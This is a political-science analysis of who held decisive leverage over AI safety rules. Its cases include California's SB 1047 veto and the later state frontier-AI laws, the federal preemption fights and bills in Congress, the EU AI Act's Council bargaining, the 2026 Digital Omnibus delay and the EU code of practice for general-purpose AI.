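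Sacks had warned Trump in May that voluntary testing could become compulsory, and by July it partly had. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the June order's process. The order's licensing clause did not prevent this. It states only that nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory system, and Lutnick had used a different law. Sacks, who had stopped the May signing over this fear, defended the directive in public.

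## A single veto: Governor Newsom, SB 1047 and the laws that followed

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He alone held that formal power, and the bill's supporters needed a year to get him to sign a weaker law. Sacks's phone call, by comparison, held up a presidential order for twelve days.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of lawmaking around people and groups who, like Newsom, must agree before the status quo can change. These veto players include presidents and upper houses empowered by a constitution, as well as small parties whose political leverage comes from being able to bring down a coalition. Tsebelis calls the policies that all the veto players prefer to the status quo the winset. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, so change tends to be harder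 where there are many veto players or where they want very different things.

Suppose the strictness of an AI safety law runs from 0, meaning no law, to 10. The legislature would like a 6 and the governor a 2, and each prefers whichever option is closer to that ideal. If there is no law yet, the governor will accept anything from 0 to 4, because a law at 4 is as far from his ideal as no law at all. The legislature will accept anything in that range too, so the winset, the range of laws acceptable to both, is 0 to 4. The governor would sign a bill at 3 but veto one at 5. The legislature does best by proposing something just under 4, but it has to guess the governor's limit. In California, it can also override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

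### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in Biden's order, and whose training cost more than $100 million. Hardly any existing model was that large. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also imposed some duties on companies that rented out computing power for training.

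Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* points out that SB 1047 would have made the 2023 White House commitments legally binding on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Wiener weakened the bill in the legislature. Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, reports that in August he dropped a planned Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury after advice from industry. KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) reports that he also removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. A smaller Board of Frontier Models survived. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, so it and other companies influenced the terms before the bill reached Newsom.

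### The votes and the override that nobody tried

| | Senate | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 40 | 80 |
| Votes for the final bill | 30 | 48 |
| Votes against | 9 | 16 |
| Seats with no recorded vote | 1 | 16 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 27 | 54 |
| Result | 3 more than needed | 6 too few |

The Senate passed the bill with enough votes to override a veto, but the Assembly did not. If all 48 Assembly supporters had voted to override, they would still have needed six of the members who had opposed the bill or not voted. Five of those members would have had to join them before a sixth could decide the outcome, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 for the veto's survival. Newsom had decisive leverage. Under California's rules, the bill would have become law without his signature if he had done nothing by the deadline.

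Support for an override was probably weaker than the 48 votes suggest. A member who expects a veto can vote for a bill to please its supporters and leave the governor to deal with the industry. Opposition had also grown over the summer, even as Wiener softened the bill. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1.

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reproduces the legislature's record of the bill, which ends with the veto still awaiting consideration. California's legislators had not overridden a governor since 1979. They had also finished their regular work for the two-year session on 31 August, so they would have had to return during an election campaign to defy a governor from the majority's own party, whose signature they needed on other bills. These reasons probably mattered more than being six votes short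 of an override.

### Who pressed the governor

Newsom had a month to decide on the bill, which Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed. The Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California officials in the first half of 2024, on this bill and dozens of other policies. That is a tiny sum for either company, and personal connections may have counted for more. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill, hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist, and that Ron Conway, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly lobbied hard too. Conway had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall.

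Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Their opposition made a veto easier for a Democratic governor to defend. Lofgren argued that the federal government should handle the issue and said Congress was already working on it.

Musk and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill. So did more than 125 actors, directors and musicians, who signed a letter asking Newsom not to side with "a few Silicon Valley giants". Some employees of leading AI companies told him the requirements were feasible. Anthropic gave the amended bill qualified support, writing to Newsom in August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

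About two weeks before the veto, Newsom told the *Los Angeles Times* that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". The remark is better evidence that he was undecided in mid-September than that the last caller had decisive leverage, of the kind Sacks had on the morning Trump called off his signing. Nobody has identified a last caller, and Newsom had a reason to sound open to both sides while both were lobbying him. If he was undecided, any of several people might have tipped the decision, and it can't have followed simply from the principle he later gave as his reason.

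### Newsom's reasons and the rival explanations

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted the rules to depend on how people used a model and to be based on better evidence.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, didn't believe the first objection. Weeks earlier Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on small companies, and covering small models would have made that worse. Mowshowitz thought a broader bill would have been more likely to be vetoed. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with him while the bill was going through the legislature, when a governor who wanted a wider bill could have asked for one.

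The best test of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 is what he signed afterwards. His 2025 law, SB 53, also concentrates on the largest developers, so the narrow scope of SB 1047 can't have been a fundamental obstacle. His demand for evidence is a more credible reason for the veto. On the day of the veto, he announced that a group of experts would advise the state, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency rules, and Wiener drew on it when he wrote SB 53.

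Several other explanations are possible. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who couldn't predict the bill's effects may have heard many warnings from industry and chosen the safer course. Transformer blames donors and Newsom's presidential ambitions. His record partly supports this, since he had twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in autonomous trucks. But he also signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children that a trade group representing Meta, Google and Amazon opposed, and he signed 17 AI bills in the month before the veto. Most Hollywood donors, meanwhile, supported SB 1047.

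Newsom may have vetoed the bill to please donors or because he sincerely wanted to protect the industry. Either motive would have led to much the same decision, and the public record doesn't show which one mattered more. If he vetoed it because Conway and other investors asked him to, their leverage changed the outcome. If he would have protected California's technology companies anyway, the investors were lucky in Barry's sense, because they would have got the veto without asking. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed the bill, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a healthy technology sector was critical to the state's budget. Lukes and Haglund would count that dependence as a form of business power.

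### How long the veto held

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) give many of the details.

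| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

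For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum fine for a first violation falls from $100 million to $1 million. In terms of the earlier example, only Wiener's second bill was inside the winset. The veto delayed a California law by a year and has so far kept the shutdown requirement out of state law for more than two years. In 2026 Newsom signed two more AI safety bills, which set up a system of independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. Neither requires a "kill switch" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

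Hochul got New York's bill changed without vetoing it. The legislature had passed a stricter version in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Because legislators knew she could veto it, she was able to negotiate a version closer to SB 53, which she signed. Newsom might have got a law he could accept in 2024 if his office had told Wiener its terms.

The companies' position also changed. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but it and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The bill passed the state's House unanimously and its Senate with five votes against. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that the company preferred a federal law but that matching state laws could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

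Matching laws also reduce any single governor's leverage. A company that has to publish a safety plan in three states must still publish it if one of them repeals its law. If any one law would be enough to make the company publish, each of the three states has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Newsom could block the whole approach in 2024 because no other state had adopted it.

### The fight over a federal freeze

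In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose the provision that month, and 17 Republican governors objected in late June.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the freeze's main advocate in the Senate. The freeze would have lasted five years, with some exceptions for laws of that kind. A day later she withdrew her support and joined Democrats in moving to delete the freeze. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, and Cruz voted with the majority.

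Going by the final count alone, each of the 99 senators had a degree of responsibility of only 1/49, because 48 others would have had to switch before one more could save the freeze. But the outcome was settled before the vote, and a day earlier the numbers had been much closer. The Senate's 47 Democrats and allied independents needed four Republicans for a majority, since a tie would have kept the freeze in the bill. Josh Hawley and Susan Collins were openly opposed, and Blackburn's switch added a third. Her switch was decisive if exactly one other Republican was ready to vote against the compromise. If two were, the opponents had a majority without her. Several Republicans had voiced doubts, so nobody can be sure how many would have done so, but once she abandoned the compromise, Cruz no longer had one to offer them.

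The governors and attorneys general could not vote in the Senate, but they could make the freeze embarrassing for senators from their own states. They very likely influenced the result, though no single signature on their letters mattered much, and senators such as Hawley had their own reasons for opposing the freeze.

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened those states with the loss of some federal broadband money. But a president can't repeal a state law, so the order could work only if judges agreed with the government or states gave in. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and the Illinois law followed in July. The order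 apparently hadn't settled the matter, because in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws, on the ground that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as Biometric Update reported.

Almost a year after the December order, the real White House had still not managed to override state laws, unlike the one in *AI 2027*.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It borrowed heavily from the state laws and added licensed private organisations to check the largest developers, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the ban to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most, while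 leaving states free to regulate how companies offer and use AI products.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft a true compromise, one that "everyone hates". The institute opposed passing it as written but thought a similar bill with a narrower override of state laws and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

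Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which sorts developers by size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit. A licensed evaluator must also assess whether a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, controls catastrophic risks well enough. The bill counts the risks as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh them, which leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, welcomed the bill's narrower override of state laws in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

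Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, worked on a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Their work sped up in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 10 September they were reported to be considering introducing the bill within a week (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Less than three weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee couldn't take up a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

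Anthropic was meanwhile circulating a draft federal bill of its own, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that, under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

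Democrats won both chambers in November. Senator John Hickenlooper complained in a letter that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked the candidates for majority leader to provide a plan (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One of them, Chris Van Hollen, promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

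Hickenlooper thought his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Under the usual rules, it would then need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of the House and 67 votes in the Senate, including at least eleven Republicans. Trump can therefore block any federal AI law that lacks very broad support until his term ends in January 2029.

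### What inaction can achieve

A politician can exercise leverage by doing nothing. A committee chair can stop a bill by never scheduling it, just as a governor can by vetoing it, but the chair doesn't have to write a veto message. By the same test, inaction is decisive only if that person could have changed the outcome by acting. Cruz had more power to block an AI law than to pass one, because he could keep a bill from leaving his committee but couldn't deliver 60 votes for it.

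When several people are blocking the same bill, none of them has decisive leverage. If the committee chair and the president would both block it, persuading one won't get it passed unless someone also persuades the other. Each can point out that the bill would have failed anyway. This is one reason Congress can go years without passing a law that many of its members say they want.

Who gains from inaction depends on which laws are already in force. In 2024 California had no frontier AI law, so the veto left developers without new duties. In 2025 the states already had AI laws, so supporters of the freeze needed Congress to act. By 2026, without a federal law, companies had to answer to a growing number of state legislatures. They had less to gain by holding out in negotiations over a federal law, which may help explain why OpenAI, after opposing SB 1047, was lobbying Congress for mandatory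 safety requirements by September. The company had other reasons too, including a cyberattack in July that began with one of its own tests.

Lofgren got the veto she wanted in 2024, but two years later Congress still had not passed a law to take SB 1047's place. SB 1047 took almost eight months to go from introduction to veto, far longer than the crisis in *AI 2027* lasts. Unless Congress acts first, a developer that lost control of a model in 2027 would be subject to laws that states had already passed, such as California's requirement to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours.

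## A blocking minority: the EU AI Act negotiations

Germany, France and Italy, the EU's three most populous countries, have almost half of its people, but they could not stop an AI bill by themselves the way California's governor could. In November 2023 they opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Less than three months later, all three voted for an AI Act that contained such rules.

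### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes almost every EU law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments vote, can each amend the proposal. It becomes law only if both approve the same text. They usually agree on that text in trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The government holding the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for all 27, within a mandate from their ambassadors.

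Under the voting rule set out in the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a law needs the votes of at least 55 per cent of the governments (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking minority, a group of governments large enough to stop a decision, therefore needs to represent more than 35 per cent of the population. It must also include at least four governments, so a law opposed by only three passes however many people they represent. Thirteen governments of any size can also block a law, because only 14 are left in favour. An abstention counts as a vote against.

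### Three governments without a fourth

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace how later drafts added them. France helped add them in 2022, when it held the Council presidency and the Council's draft first put duties on some general-purpose AI. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for every foundation model. After a trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators were close to a two-tier compromise, with light duties for all models and stricter ones for the most powerful, which were mostly American.

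Then France and Germany, with Italy's support, told the other governments that they no longer wanted any binding rules for these models. Table.Media (2023) reported that the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting on 10 November because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*) that he gave the law at most a 10 per cent chance as he left the room. Five days later he put it at 50 per cent.

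In a joint discussion paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in how people use it, so the Act should regulate uses and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to provide a model card for each model, describing its abilities, limits and safety tests. There would be no sanctions at first, but regulators could impose them later if companies kept breaking the code. The three governments also opposed a two-tier system.

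Table.Media predicted that their opposition would deny the rules a qualified majority. But the 2023 population figures in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) show that they needed support from other member states.

| Governments voting against | Number | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (18.59%), France (15.16%), Italy (13.32%) | 3 | 47.07% | No, one government short |
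| The same three and Malta (0.12%) | 4 | 47.19% | Yes |
| The same three and Austria (2.00%) | 4 | 49.07% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria and Slovakia (1.21%) | 4 | 31.69% | No, too few people |

The three represented nearly half the EU's population, far more than the 35 per cent they needed, and any one of the other 24 governments could have completed their blocking minority. Trying to outvote them would have been a considerable risk for Spain because it would have had to keep all 24 on its side, so it negotiated with the three directly.

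### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and a former minister

The start-ups Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were lobbying their governments, according to sources quoted by Insurance Journal (2024). Both feared that strict rules would leave them further behind American companies, which already had more money, data and computing power.

Cédric O, who was in charge of Mistral's EU relations, was an unusually well-connected lobbyist. He was a former French secretary of state for digital affairs and sat on the government's committee on generative AI. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* says President Emmanuel Macron listened to him. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in tech companies, and that his shares in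 Mistral had reportedly earned him €23 million. PYMNTS reported that Catherine Morin-Desailly accused him and Mistral in the French Senate of influencing the government's position to weaken the Act. Aleph Alpha also had good access to government, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between the company and German policy-makers from June to November 2023.

France's change of position fits the senator's accusation. France had helped extend the Act to general-purpose AI in 2022, then reversed itself after Mistral was founded in April 2023. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between, which gave any French government a reason to worry about falling behind. According to ANSA's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024), Paris was determined that Europe should not miss out on AI as it had on the internet and social media. A government with that aim might have protected Mistral without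 hearing from O. Mistral very likely influenced the details of the French position, but it is harder to show that France would have accepted the October compromise if O had stayed out of the argument.

MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* later revealed that Mistral had been negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. This weakened the argument that looser rules would help Europe compete with American companies, since Microsoft might share the benefit.

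### The December compromise

On 19 November the Commission proposed a text that kept the two tiers but softened the duties. The text relied on model cards and voluntary codes of practice and did not mention sanctions. The Parliament wanted more. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models.

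Both sides had a lot to lose if the talks failed. The Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and its co-lead negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, called 6 December "the last date". The three governments supported most of the Act and had said in their paper that Europe needed a comprehensive AI law, so blocking it would have meant giving up something they wanted. The last trilogue opened on 6 December and ended in a deal on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks.

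Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

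The Commission said at the time that the EU's threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The stricter tier therefore applied first to American companies, although it would also apply to Mistral if Mistral trained a large enough model.

### How Germany settled the February vote

The deal still needed the governments' approval, and in January 2024 France and Germany tried to assemble a blocking minority, according to EDRi's *Council to vote on EU AI Act*. Austria was unhappy about data protection, and PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* noted that four dissenting countries could have derailed the law. But Pinsent Masons reported that an EU official had told Politico the other governments did not share the views of France, Germany and Italy.

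Germany's government was divided. The Social Democrats and Greens supported the deal, while the Free Democrats, the smallest party in the coalition, resisted it through their digital minister, Volker Wissing. Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported on 29 January that other countries were waiting to see what Germany would do. German governments usually abstain in the Council when their coalition parties can't agree, and an abstention would have counted against the Act. Wissing could therefore deny the Act Germany's vote without persuading his coalition partners to oppose it.

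Wissing gave way the next day. His spokesman said that he had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*. The request seems to have achieved little, because legislators were still dealing with overlaps between the Act and medical-device law in 2026. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, wrote that Wissing had been isolated within the coalition and that Berlin's decision tipped the balance decisively against Paris.

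Three governments can't block a law, so if Germany, France, Italy and Austria had all been ready to vote against the Act, any one of them could have saved it by switching. Austria, with 2 per cent of the population, would have mattered as much as Germany. Slovakia also had reservations. If it had joined the four, the group could have lost any one member except Germany and still blocked the Act, at least on 2023 population shares. Without Germany, the others would have had only 31.69 per cent of the population, too little to block it. Germany therefore had decisive leverage with or without Slovakia, provided the others were prepared to vote no. That is doubtful for Italy, which had not declared its position.

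On 2 February the ambassadors approved the deal unanimously. Based on that vote alone, each of the 27 governments has a degree of responsibility of 1/4, because it would have needed three others, representing enough people, to defect before its own vote could defeat the Act. Malta gets the same score as Germany, even though nobody was waiting for Malta's decision.

### What the three governments gained

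| Demand in November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| No two-tier system | Two tiers |
| Codes of conduct instead of legal duties | Legal duties, with a code of practice as one way to show compliance |
| Model cards as the compulsory element | Documentation for most models; testing and risk reduction for the most powerful |
| No sanctions at first | Duties from August 2025, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover from August 2026 |

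The three governments failed to remove the binding rules, but got a year without fines and an important role for a code of practice. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France won a little more in January, including regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a reference to business secrecy. The definition of systemic risk did not change. A French official said, "The French position has become favourable because we have been heard," though a government that has just dropped its opposition has a strong incentive to say this.

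The updates could still be valuable. As training runs grow, the Commission can use secondary legislation to raise the threshold, which would keep smaller developers out of the stricter tier. But the Parliament or the Council can object, so France would again need allies.

### Did large American companies win?

Most studies of lobbying on the Act measure access. Corporate Europe Observatory counts meetings, and Social Europe notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three European commissioners in one day. Such counts show who got a hearing, but a company may ask for many meetings because it is losing. A better test is to compare what lobbyists asked for with what the law contains, although Dür warned that this can credit them with results that would have happened anyway.

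On foundation models, the large companies' trade associations did not get what they asked for. CCIA Europe and 14 other associations wanted the rules to cover only high-risk uses, not the underlying technology. DIGITALEUROPE (2023) supported the move by some governments to limit the duties to transparency. The final Act regulates the technology itself, and its heaviest duties fall on the companies with the largest models.

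In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory and two allied groups nevertheless said that lobbying had "largely exempted" general-purpose AI from the rules. This is fair for models below the threshold, whose developers mainly have to provide information, but wrong for models above it, which include the best ones from OpenAI and Google. By late October, before the three governments published their paper, the Parliament had also given up its demand for equal duties on all models, so the governments' campaign can't explain that concession.

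The claim is stronger for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that negotiators had already agreed to let companies assess for themselves whether a system posed a high risk. The final Act allows a company to decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, but the company must document its reasons and register the system. It can't use the exemption for systems that profile people, and regulators can overrule its decision. The exemption was a real gain for business, though it benefited thousands of European companies as well as large American ones.

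### The Digital Omnibus

The Act took effect in stages from 1 August 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The Parliament and Council failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

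| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay also has a permanent effect. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities. Companies can keep selling new units of the same model. A firm that launches a recruitment tool in 2027 can therefore sell it for years without meeting requirements that would have applied under the old date. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only bought itself time, but that time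 may be very valuable to a company with a product ready to launch.

The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope to machinery law, where the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements. Legislators tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Finland had warned in the governments' written comments (2026) that new prohibitions could delay the Omnibus. But those who wanted to postpone parts of the Act needed a deal before August, so they were probably more willing to accept the ban.

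Several groups had wanted looser rules. According to the Council's announcement of the final vote, the Omnibus dates back to October 2024, when EU leaders asked for action on two reports about Europe's weak competitiveness, by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. In November 2024 the leaders called for a "simplification revolution". In July 2025, according to news reports, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems.

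The EU also faced pressure from Washington. Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reported that legislators who had helped write the Act feared the EU would weaken it under pressure from the Trump administration and American technology companies. During the final debate, the Greens and The Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. But EU leaders had started asking for simpler rules before Trump won the 2024 election. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the AI Act specifically, but the delay had enough support within Europe that it might well have happened anyway.

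The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and published the first standards only in October 2026. If they had finished on time, the Commission would have lost its best argument for the delay. The standards bodies may therefore have had decisive leverage, even if they never meant to use it.

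The Commission's leverage is clearer, because only the Commission could propose the change. If it had done nothing, the high-risk duties would have applied on 2 August 2026, even if many governments and companies objected. Opponents of the foundation-model rules could have won in 2023 by preventing a decision, but by 2025 opponents of the high-risk rules needed the Commission to propose a new law and both the Parliament and the Council to pass it.

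The Omnibus kept the two tiers for general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began on schedule in August 2026. For a frontier developer, the three governments' defeat in 2023 therefore matters more than the delay they and others obtained in 2026. But the Act's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, so they might not apply to a model like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which OpenBrain uses internally.

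## Signing or refusing: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce the risks they find, but it leaves open which tests to run and how much risk is acceptable. The EU wants technical standards to settle these details, but they take years to write. Legislators therefore told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to organise a code of practice for use until the standards are ready. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must find another way to show that it obeys the law.

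A developer asked to sign the code can have leverage through consent, the ability to change an outcome by withholding agreement. If refusing has fewer drawbacks than signing, the developer can stay out and keep control of its own conduct. If the regulator needs the developer's signature, the developer may also be able to get the code changed.

### What signatories promise and what they get

The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. A signatory fills in a standard form describing each model and adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

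artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through the safety chapter's ten commitments. A company writes a safety framework, identifies the serious risks a model could pose, tests for them, adds safeguards and reports the results to the AI Office. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It must not release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but it sets the criteria for acceptability itself. The company therefore keeps much of the real authority over a release, although the AI Office can challenge its reasoning.

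The code also requires a company to specify who within it is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and providing assurance that the system works. A company whose chief executive made every safety decision alone would have trouble completing this part of its framework.

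In return, signatories get an easier way to prove that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office mainly checks whether they follow the code and has promised not to treat every early shortfall as a broken commitment. A company that refuses to sign must explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can also comment on updates to the code and join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply it.

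### Eight months of drafting

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, chaired one of the groups on safety. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025). The first draft came out in November 2024 and the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May.

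The biggest change to the safety chapter was in how it treated risks to people's rights. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. In the third draft, of March 2025, the chairs moved it to a list of further risks that companies could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code still doesn't require every signatory to assess discrimination, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide what else to assess. The chairs also cut the number of safety commitments from 16 to ten, but they did so partly by merging them, so the cut isn't a measure of how much weaker the chapter became.

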